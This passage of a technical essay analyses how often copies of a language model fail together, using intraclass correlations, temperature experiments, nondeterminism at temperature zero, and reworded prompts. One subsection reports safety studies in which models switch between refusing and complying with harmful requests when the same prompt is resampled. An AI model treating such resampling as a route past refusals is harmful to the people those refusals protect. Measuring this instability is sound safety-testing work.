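An ICC based on passes and failures doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, which matters when people compare or combine the copies' answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, so that two copies both fail 36% of the time. If the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails, the two copies give matching wrong answers 36% of the time. If its failures are split equally among six wrong answers, they match only 6% of the time. A vote among many copies would settle on the wrong answer in the first case and the right answer in the second, because the vote picks the most common answer.

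If the model gives wrong answer a with probability qₐ, two copies both fail with probability θ² = (Σ qₐ)² and give the same wrong answer with probability Σ qₐ². These probabilities are equal only when every failure produces the same wrong answer, as on a yes-or-no question.

A shared weakness can produce more varied errors when a task requires a long answer. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on pictures of wires that never cross. The model had to follow one wire from its start and list the coloured dots along it in order, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of six models, succeeded on 76.7% of wires, compared with 51.8% for GPT-5.4 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

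For every model, 40% to 54% of the errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire and then switched to a nearby one. Other errors included starting at the wrong dot, stopping too soon and listing extra dots. Hong and colleagues then drew a single spiral and wound it more tightly while keeping its length the same. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people still scored 98.6% on the tightest spirals. As the turns got closer together, jumps to the next turn made up a growing share of most models' errors.

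A tightly wound spiral is thus hard for every copy of the model, and copies given the same one will tend to fail together. Their lists may still differ, because a copy that jumps after the second dot reports a different sequence from one that jumps after the fifth. If one spot on the image is especially confusing, most copies may jump there and give identical wrong lists. The error types come from many different images, so they show a common weakness but not how often two copies make the same mistake on one image. To measure that, a tester would have to save the answers as well as the scores.

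### Evidence that long tasks fail less consistently

The strongest evidence against a picture of fixed, repeatable failures comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI systems fail by doing the same wrong thing every time or by behaving erratically, and divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the right answer to a question and the model's average answer over many samples. The variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The main statistic, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

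For example, suppose a question has four options, the right answer is C, and the error is a squared distance. Each answer is four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. A model that always picks A has an error of 2, all of it bias. A second model picks A half the time and B half the time, so its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Its bias² is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 and its variance is 0.5, so a quarter of its error is variance. Both models fail every time, so a pass-or-fail score would show no sampling variance for either, but this measure also counts changes from one wrong answer to another as variance. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a related formula that compares probabilities by their logarithms. They report that the squared version gives similar trends.

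When the only outcomes are pass and fail, the measure has a simple link to the ICC. The error on an input is θ, the bias² is θ² and the variance is θ(1 − θ). Hence

error-incoherence = E[θ(1 − θ)] / μ = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

This equals the probability that a second run succeeds after the first has failed. For the four models in the LeetCode table, it ranges from about 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash.

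Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and in most experiments they took at least 30 samples per question. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge), questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, whose tasks are issues in real software projects. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

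Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the samples for each question at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Length may still not be the cause, since a model might reason for longer when it is already switching between answers. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

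On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues also varied the prompts, using ten random sets of worked examples per question and drawing three samples with each set. Samples with different examples had different inputs in the sense used here, so some of the variance may come from the examples rather than from random decoding. A company that sends identical prompts to several copies would not get that part of the variance. The trend also appeared on SWE-bench, where this objection doesn't apply because the researchers simply ran each task 30 times.

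The SWE-bench result and the high ICCs for coding agents can both be right, because the two analyses score different things. Srinivasan and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if it resolves the issue, while Hägele and colleagues record the result of every test separately. Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which the agent always fails and nine of which it fails half the time. The agent never solves the task, so every attempt gets the same pass-or-fail score. Scored test by test, however, 41% of its error is variance, because the other tests it fails change from one attempt to the next.

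Variance can account for a rising share of error while bias still accounts for a large share. Given this trend, retrying or combining attempts should help more on tasks with long sequences than the results for short ones suggest. But the trend doesn't mean that copies fail independently on long tasks, which would require all the tasks to be equally hard.

### Why sampling noise can look larger than question noise

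In most of the tests Wang examined, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, sampling added more noise to the difference between two models' scores on the same questions than the choice of questions did. This appears to contradict the ICCs above even more directly, but it doesn't describe the outcomes of one model.

When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels, because questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. The sampling noise doesn't cancel, because each model makes its own random draws. For models A and B,

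Var(A − B) = Var(θ_A − θ_B) + E[θ_A(1 − θ_A)] + E[θ_B(1 − θ_B)]

Suppose both models fail 40% of the time and have an ICC of 0.75. Each model's variance is then 0.24, with 0.18 from questions and 0.06 from sampling. If the correlation between θ_A and θ_B is 0.9, questions contribute only 2 × 0.18 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.036 to the variance of the difference, while sampling contributes 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. Sampling therefore accounts for 77% of the variance of the difference, compared with a quarter of each model's variance.

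When a model is compared with its own copy, both have the same chance θ of answering each question correctly, so the question part of the difference is zero and sampling causes all of it. The copies still tend to fail together, because the questions that are hard for one are equally hard for the other. A large share of sampling noise in a comparison is therefore not evidence that copies of one model fail independently.

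Wang's data allow a rough ICC estimate of 0.5 for single models. The failure probabilities roughly follow a beta distribution whose two parameters add up to 1, and the ICC is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). This estimate is well below the LeetCode median, but it is probably too low for any one model, because Wang fitted the curve to groups of models with similar accuracy and so counted differences between models on the same question as sampling noise. Wang also found that the parameters tend to have a smaller sum for more accurate models, which implies a higher ICC.

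### How the mix of tasks changes the ICC

Each of these ICCs depends on the set of tasks as well as the model. Suppose a model never fails an easy task, fails a medium one half the time and always fails a hard one. If a test has as many easy tasks as hard ones, and a share m of its tasks are medium, then μ = 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and the sampling variance is 0.25m, so the ICC is 1 − m. The model would have an ICC of 0.8 on a test with 20% medium tasks and 0.2 on one with 80%, even though its failure rate at each level of difficulty is the same on both tests.

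The same effect makes it risky to rank models by ICC. On the LeetCode problems, runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed 17.4% of the time, and runs of Gemini 3 Flash 12.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash still has the higher ICC, 0.65 against 0.59, because it fails nearly half its runs, and independent runs with that failure rate would disagree almost 50% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash fails fewer than a fifth of its runs, so independent runs would disagree 31% of the time.

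Zhou and colleagues warn that a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would allow more sampling variance. When they recalculated their results on random sets of 50 of the 99 problems, the median ICC mostly stayed between 0.69 and 0.80. For Gemini 3 Flash alone, it ranged from about 0.45 to 0.69. These sets all came from the same 99 problems, so results on benchmarks with different problems could vary more.

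A company therefore can't apply a published benchmark's ICC to its own work. If its customers mostly ask things that the model either always or never gets right, copies will fail together more often than the company would expect from the benchmark. If most requests are ones the model gets right about half the time, second attempts will help more. The company can measure the ICC on a sample of its own tasks, which may not take many runs. In the LeetCode data, two runs per problem on half the problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

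## Experiments that change the temperature

An ICC depends on the temperature of the runs as well as on the tasks. The LeetCode figures, for example, come mostly from runs at a temperature of 0.3, where low-scoring tokens are rarely sampled. A higher temperature makes the copies' answers differ more, but whether that stops the copies from failing together depends on how much higher the model scores wrong answers than right ones.

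### One choice between two tokens

Suppose a model answers with a single token, and only two tokens have any real chance, one right and one wrong. If the wrong token's score is higher by g, the softmax formula gives the right token a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(g/T))

| Score of the right token | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the wrong one | almost 0% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 12% |
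| 0.5 below the wrong one | 0.7% | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| 4 above the wrong one | almost 100% | 99.97% | 98.2% | 88% |

At a temperature of 0.1, θ is close to 0 or 1 in every row, so copies given the same input nearly always agree. Raising the temperature to 0.5 changes θ a lot in the middle row, where the choice is close, but barely changes it in the other two. When the right token trails by 4, at least one of ten copies answers correctly 0.3% of the time at T = 0.5, 17% at T = 1 and 72% at T = 2.

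The bottom row shows the cost. A higher temperature also makes the model fail on inputs that it would otherwise get right. Suppose the right token leads by 4 on 90% of inputs and trails by 4 on the other 10%:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy fails | 10.0% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| ICC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Two copies both fail | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Ten copies all fail | 10.0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

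At the higher temperature, the intraclass correlation (ICC) falls by two thirds, but two copies fail together almost as often as before because each copy fails nearly twice as often. The higher temperature helps only someone who runs many copies and can recognise a right answer among them.

A long answer contains many such choices, so the odds of an error at one token aren't the odds that the whole run fails. If an answer depends on twenty choices, the right token leads by 4 at each, and any error ruins the answer, the run fails 0.7% of the time at T = 0.5, 30% at T = 1 and 92% at T = 2. In real answers, many alternative tokens are harmless, a model can sometimes correct an error later, and an unlikely token may even start a better line of reasoning, so experiments are needed to show how θ changes for whole answers.

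### How success on whole tasks changes

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) gave four fairly small models questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. On some, the model always succeeded at temperature zero, and its success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose. On the others, it always failed at temperature zero, and its success rate rose to a single peak and then fell. The peak was sometimes just above zero, usually on fairly easy questions where the greedy answer was wrong. Every copy failed these questions at temperature zero, but a little randomness was enough for most copies to get them right.

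At the other extreme, a temperature of 2.0, all of the models tested in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) failed to produce complete responses in most cases. Copies at such a setting fail together however low the ICC is, because nearly every run fails. The same happened with copies of GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions.

Between these extremes, a higher temperature often changes the average failure rate only slightly, and it can raise or lower it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures from 0 to 1 in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. About 60% of the combinations were most accurate at zero and 40% at a higher setting. If temperature made no difference, zero would have been best in only about a quarter of the combinations, so zero does have an overall advantage.

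Some answers barely change with temperature. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) asked a model to rate people's abilities from short descriptions, 20 times per item and condition at each temperature. The ratings stayed highly stable from 0 to 2.0. The paper attributes this to nearly all of the probability being on one response, as in the outer rows of the two-token table. If that response is wrong, a user can't get a better one by raising the temperature a little and asking again.

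### Problems solved only at some temperatures

Models solve different problems most reliably at different temperatures, so copies run at a mix of temperatures might fail together less often than copies run at one. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* with four small Qwen3 models on five sets of reasoning problems. They made 1,024 attempts per problem at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, and one attempt at zero. With the attempts from all temperatures pooled, the models solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more problems than with the 1,024 attempts at 0.6 alone.

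Pooling attempts from several temperatures also increases the number of attempts, so Wu and colleagues tested whether more attempts alone would help. They used one model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Raising the number of attempts at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems, once they had checked the reasoning to exclude lucky guesses. Spreading attempts over several temperatures solved two more problems (about 6.7 percentage points).

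When a model solves a single problem at one temperature but not at another, chance is hard to rule out as the reason. The model solved one AIME problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still be about a 14% chance that every attempt at 0.9 failed. There were other problems that the model did not solve at any temperature. Average accuracy was almost the same at all temperatures because it depends mostly on the easy problems.

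Orly and colleagues find that mixing temperatures brings only modest gains over a single well-chosen one. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, and a copy solves each problem 4% of the time at its best temperature but almost never at the other. If 50 copies are split evenly between the two temperatures, at least one copy solves a given problem 64% of the time. If a copy solves either problem 3% of the time at some temperature in between, running all 50 copies there raises that figure to 78%. If a copy succeeds only 1% of the time there, the figure falls to 39%. Splitting the copies therefore helps only when the in-between temperature cuts the success rate by more than half. In the experiments, the best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of copies. Choosing a single temperature to suit the number of copies recovered much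 of that gain.

### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Two copies given the same input often write different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This can happen because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

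Servers process many users' requests in batches to save time, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. A prompt's scores therefore shift very slightly depending on how busy the server is. This matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a recipe in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the arithmetic puts "butter" first, and everything after that word can differ.

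Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference in wording is not evidence that the model's failures vary.

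In other experiments, repeated runs did produce different outcomes. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports results from five models, each run ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some sets, the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. The chosen answers were usually more stable than the surrounding text. On a navigation task, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but the full text matched for only 46%.

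Results on college mathematics were much less stable. GPT-4o got 44 of the 100 questions right in every run, 12 wrong in every run and 44 right in only some runs. Its median accuracy was 69%. This implies an ICC between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on how evenly right and wrong answers were split on the 44 mixed questions. So even at temperature zero, copies of a model on a commercial service can be far from perfectly correlated. Some of the variation may come from the scoring program, which could misread answers in an unusual format. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama 3 model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its results were fully repeatable.

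*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) isolates the effect of rounding by testing models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or just under 3 of the 30 problems. The variation almost vanished with a more precise 32-bit format.

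Each copy normally has its own random numbers, but copies in the same batch share a batch size, which can affect rounding. According to Thinking Machines Lab, most software for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in a language model, gives a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch. Copies sent together at temperature zero may therefore round the same way and agree, while copies sent an hour apart may not. A tester who sends all the repetitions at once could then overestimate how repeatable the service is over a week.

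Engineers can remove the variation by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in another serving program. Exact repeatability helps engineers find bugs, but it makes copies useless as backups for each other.

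### Unsafe answers and refusals

Safety testers often run each prompt once at temperature zero. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) examines what this misses. One small model, Gemma-3N, received each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. Averaged over the prompts, the rate of unsafe or otherwise unacceptable answers was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

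Broadwater treats the failures at temperature zero as evidence of random unsafe behaviour, but a few prompts that always fail could produce the same average. The small rise in failures with temperature could come with either a large or a small change in how often copies fail together.

In a second part of the study, four models answered about 225 prompts three times each at temperature zero, and 14.4% of the runs failed. For 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three runs failed. If each model's failures had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, that figure would have been only about 65%. The failures were concentrated on a few prompts, and on several of these all three runs failed.

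Broadwater then ran the same prompts up to 100 times. On some of them, a model switched between refusing and complying, even at temperature zero. Broadwater also reports that estimated failure probabilities rise with the number of runs. More runs make a tester more likely to see at least one failure on a prompt, but they shouldn't raise the average share of runs that fail.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured such switching at several temperatures. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters received 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each temperature. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

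| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Part of the disagreement at temperature 0 comes from the labelling. Larsen traces at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen2.5 to the labelling model alone. The increase in disagreement at higher temperatures is too large for the labelling to explain. Still, more than three quarters of the requests got the same label every time at temperature 1.

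The right response to most of the unstable requests is debatable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs got the same label. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. This fits the two-token example, in which a moderate change in temperature matters most when the scores are close.

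Full compliance did not increase as refusals became less consistent. It was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, where Larsen suspects that some answers were too incoherent to help anyone. Broadwater found more failures at higher temperatures, perhaps because that study, unlike Larsen's, counts incoherent answers as failures.

### Agreement between runs at different temperatures

No published study seems to have measured the ICC of task failures at several temperatures. The nearest evidence is on whether runs give the same answer, right or wrong. Researchers often report this agreement as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both equal 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is the same form as the ICC formula for passes and failures.

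In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, GPT-4o extracted facts from veterinary records, and the average kappa between runs fell only from 0.98 at temperature 0 to 0.93 at temperature 1. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a model assessed suicide risk in 100 transcripts from a youth helpline. In one condition, where the model reasoned step by step, alpha for low-risk ratings fell much further, from 0.97 to 0.61. The longer reasoning may explain the difference, because it gives random draws more chances to change the result.

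Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, come closest to splitting the variance at each temperature. They studied models that judge which of two answers is better, using 40 pairs of answers and 48 wordings of the instructions. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical requests to one Qwen model got different verdicts fell from about 35% to about 0.6%, while the variance due to wording rose nearly fivefold. A Gemma model showed both changes, but they were smaller.

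Their explanation uses a model with two equally common prompts. One option leads by a on the first prompt and trails by a on the second. In the terms used here, the correlation between two runs on the same prompt is

ρ = tanh²(a/2T)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as a/2T grows. With a lead of 1, ρ is 0.06 at T = 2, 0.21 at T = 1, 0.58 at T = 0.5 and 0.97 at T = 0.2. Each option still wins half the time on average, so the total variance stays the same. Lowering the temperature turns sampling variance into input-driven variance. A user who sees the verdicts become more repeatable could easily think that the model has become more reliable, when the verdict simply depends more on the prompt.

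### How training can narrow the range of outputs

Softmax probabilities depend only on the ratio of the gaps between scores to the temperature. If further training doubled every gap, a temperature of 1 would produce the same probabilities as 0.5 did before. The same temperature can therefore produce very different amounts of variety in different models.

*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked models for the first word that came to mind in response to another word, with 100 repetitions. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave an average of 33.8 different first responses, Llama 27.5 and Qwen 2.6, compared with 38.4 for people. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* found similar differences between models at a single temperature of 0.7. The intraclass correlation of repeated ratings ranged from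 0.53 for Phi-4-mini to 0.96 for Qwen3-Next.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in many other ways. But *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* summarises earlier research suggesting that base models, which have learned only to continue text, give more varied output than models trained further to behave as assistants.

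Reinforcement learning could narrow the range in the same way, by raising the scores of whatever earned a reward for a successful answer. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version with additional reinforcement learning, on the 2025 AIME. The additional training helped most when each problem got only one attempt, and helped less as the number of attempts grew. After attempts at many temperatures, each model had left three of the 30 problems unsolved, and two of those were the same for both. One would expect this if the training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers disagree about how general this is, and some argue that many of an original model's rare successes are lucky guesses.

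Raising the temperature may not restore the lost variety. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* found that a temperature of 1.0 improved the results of earlier language models but significantly worsened those of newer reasoning models. If training had only widened the gaps between token scores by a constant factor, a higher temperature would exactly undo it, so training must also have changed which tokens score highest and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

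Users can't set the temperature of some reasoning models, so anyone who wants copies of such a model to behave differently has to give them different inputs.

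## Experiments that change the wording of the prompt

The simplest way to give copies different inputs is to ask the same question in different words. Rewording changes the text from which the network computes its scores, but not the information stored in the model. The model may therefore fail with probability 0.9 on one wording of a question and 0.2 on another. Two copies given different wordings share only the difficulty of the underlying question.

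Researchers have long known that models are sensitive to wording. In a 2024 study that Messing cites, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could produce a 76-point spread in accuracy. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each paraphrased five times. Scores fell, though the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. An experiment also has to repeat each wording several times to test whether rewording a prompt makes copies' failures more independent than resampling the same prompt does.

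### Rewording compared with resampling

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on reworded questions. It used 150 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 102 questions from TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods) and 150 math word problems from GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings with the same meaning, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

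In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers differed in correctness more often when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated exactly. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, one answer was right and the other wrong in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of questions right, so both answers in nearly every pair were wrong.

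Rewording also had an effect under greedy decoding (temperature zero). Repeated runs of one wording disagreed in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings disagreed in up to 16.4%. Rewording the prompt can therefore add some variety at temperature zero, where copies otherwise nearly always fail together.

*Compared to What?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It examines a method in which researchers change one detail of a prompt to see whether the model's output changes. Of 14 effects that were distinguishable from sampling noise, 12 were not distinguishable from the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. The paper notes that the two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

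### From disagreement to correlation

The earlier formula for repeated runs of one task converts these disagreement rates into correlations between copies. With D for the probability that two copies disagree, it is

ρ = 1 − D / (2μ(1 − μ))

The formula also works for copies with different wordings if both wordings come from the same pool and so have the same average failure rate. Both copies fail with probability μ − D/2, because each copy fails alone in half of all disagreements. If Qwen-3 8B gets half of its TruthfulQA answers right, the results are as follows.

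| | Same wording | Different wordings | Independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies disagree | 6.6% | 17.2% | 50% |
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Both fail | 46.7% | 41.4% | 25% |
| Second fails after a first failure | 93.4% | 82.8% | 50% |

Rewording the prompt closes only about a quarter of the gap between how often copies fail together on identical prompts and how often they would if they failed independently. In the three-level split, questions account for 66% of the variance here, wordings for 21% and sampling for 13%.

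The 50% accuracy is illustrative, but it is close to the 49.9% that the model averaged over wordings of 382 TruthfulQA questions in an earlier experiment with greedy decoding (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Same Question, Different Answers*). The exact figure matters little, since the two correlations would be 0.86 and 0.64 at either 40% or 60% accuracy. The fall in joint failures is 5.3 percentage points whatever the accuracy, because it equals half the difference between the two disagreement rates.

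### Five attempts with five wordings

Faghih and colleagues also compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Across 12 combinations of model and test, using five wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five attempts succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both changes were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations.

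The direction of both changes follows from the mathematics, so the experiment was needed only to measure their size. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly in half of its wordings and always fails in the other half. If five copies share one randomly chosen wording, they all fail half the time and all succeed half the time. If each copy gets its own random wording, each of these outcomes has a probability of 1 in 32. More generally, let θ be the probability that a copy fails on a given wording. Five copies that share one random wording all fail with a probability equal to the average of θ⁵ over wordings. With separate wordings, the probability is the fifth power of the average θ, which can't be larger. The same holds for successes, with 1 − θ in place of θ.

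With two copies, the chance that at least one succeeds and the chance that both succeed always add up to twice the average accuracy. If rewording the prompt leaves the average accuracy unchanged, any increase in one of these chances therefore lowers the other by the same amount.

Rewording the prompt thus helps someone who needs only one right answer and can recognise it. But a company that tests its product by repeating one prompt will overestimate how often several customers, each phrasing the same question in their own way, all get a correct answer.

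The comparison assumes that the shared wording is no better than average. If the user has found a wording that works unusually well, switching some copies to other wordings can cause more failures than it prevents.

### Questions that fail in every wording

Rewording a question doesn't help a copy answer it correctly if the model fails every wording. In their main experiment, Faghih and colleagues measured how common such questions are by running 18 to 21 models on each of six tests with greedy decoding. The tests were the three above, MMLU (general knowledge), BFCL (calling software tools) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The table gives the median over models.

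| Test | Wordings per question | Fails original wording | Fails every wording | Fails some, passes others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7 | 97.1% | 93.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 9 | 50.7% | 23.4% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 7 | 29.4% | 12.8% | 37.0% |
| BFCL | 10 | 25.8% | 15.9% | 23.5% |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 16.0% | 6.6% | 23.6% |
| GSM8K | 7 | 6.2% | 2.2% | 19.7% |

On SimpleQA, rewording makes almost no difference, probably because it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. When a typical model fails a question in its original wording, it succeeds in at least one other wording for 56% of TruthfulQA questions and 64% of GSM8K questions. But if only one of several wordings works, each retry still has a low chance of success. The model succeeds in most wordings for only 13% of the failed TruthfulQA questions and 28% of the failed GSM8K questions.

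Testing more wordings could only lower the share of questions that the model gets wrong under every wording. Sampling at a higher temperature might lower it too, because the model gave only one greedy answer per wording. Some of the correct answers may be luck, especially on MMLU, where each question has four options. A model that guessed at random, independently for each of seven wordings, would get at least one right 87% of the time.

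### Whether paraphrases change the question

If a paraphrase changes the meaning, the right answer may change too, and a model can appear inconsistent when it has correctly answered two different questions. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and dropped any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. To guard against changes in meaning, they kept the rest only if GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged the meaning to be the same and a separate language model found that each version implied the other. Five people then checked 1,072 pairs of questions, and their judgements matched the automatic decision for 96.9% of pairs on SimpleQA, 97.7% on GSM8K and 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

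An error rate of 2% is too small to explain the result for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA. If 2% of wordings change the prompt's meaning, about 4% of pairs contain at least one of them. Even if every such pair disagreed, that would account for only about 4 points of the 10.6-point gap between different wordings and repeated samples. The 2% estimate comes from 232 checked pairs, so the true error rate could be somewhat higher.

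Small error rates matter more for statistics that cover every wording of a question. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic decision for 2.3% of pairs. If these errors were spread at random, about 15% of questions with seven wordings would have at least one faulty wording. That isn't far below the 19.7% of GSM8K questions on which the median model has mixed results, so faulty wordings could explain much of that figure. But the errors may cluster on a few confusing questions, and some may be the annotators' own mistakes. The share of questions that a model fails in every wording is more reliable, because one faulty paraphrase can't make the model fail the other wordings.

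The agreement figures compare people with the automatic check, so they don't show how often two people would agree with each other. They also don't cover MMLU, BFCL or MATH-500.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, people agreed with 92.4% of GPT-4.1-mini's decisions about whether a paraphrase of a GSM8K question kept its meaning. Requiring a second model to approve each paraphrase raised agreement to about 97.7%. Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its usual result across the paraphrases. With GPT-5 as the second judge, this share fell slightly for Qwen-3 8B (from 4.8% to 4.2%) but roughly halved for GPT-4.1-Mini (from 2.7% to 1.4%). A strong model makes few real errors on these problems, so faulty paraphrases can cause a larger part of its apparent inconsistency.

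The average drop in accuracy from rewording may also have been partly an artefact. With the single judge, six Qwen3 models averaged 86.4% on the original GSM8K wordings and 81.0% across all wordings, a gap of 5.4 points. In the later experiment with stricter checks, the same six models averaged 89.6% and 87.5%, a gap of 2.1 points. The later set also contained fewer questions, so the checks may not account for the whole change in the gap.

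A paraphrase can also keep the meaning but make the question easier. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 machine-written paraphrases, including one of a word problem in which someone had "five pen pals and stopped writing to two". The paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", so the subtraction was no longer needed. Another six of the 400 broke off mid-sentence.

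A copy given an easier wording can succeed where another fails, so a change in difficulty has a real effect on the correlation between copies and is not a measurement error. In the main experiment, however, GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions for weaker models such as Qwen-3 8B, so it may have contributed to their gains. Copies that had to reword the questions themselves might gain less.

In a small test, Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to paraphrase a SimpleQA question several times and then answer it once with all the versions in view. Six of the models gave more correct answers, but mainly because most of them attempted an answer more often. Qwen-3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. The test doesn't show what would happen if separate copies each answered a different paraphrase.

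### Typos, templates and judges

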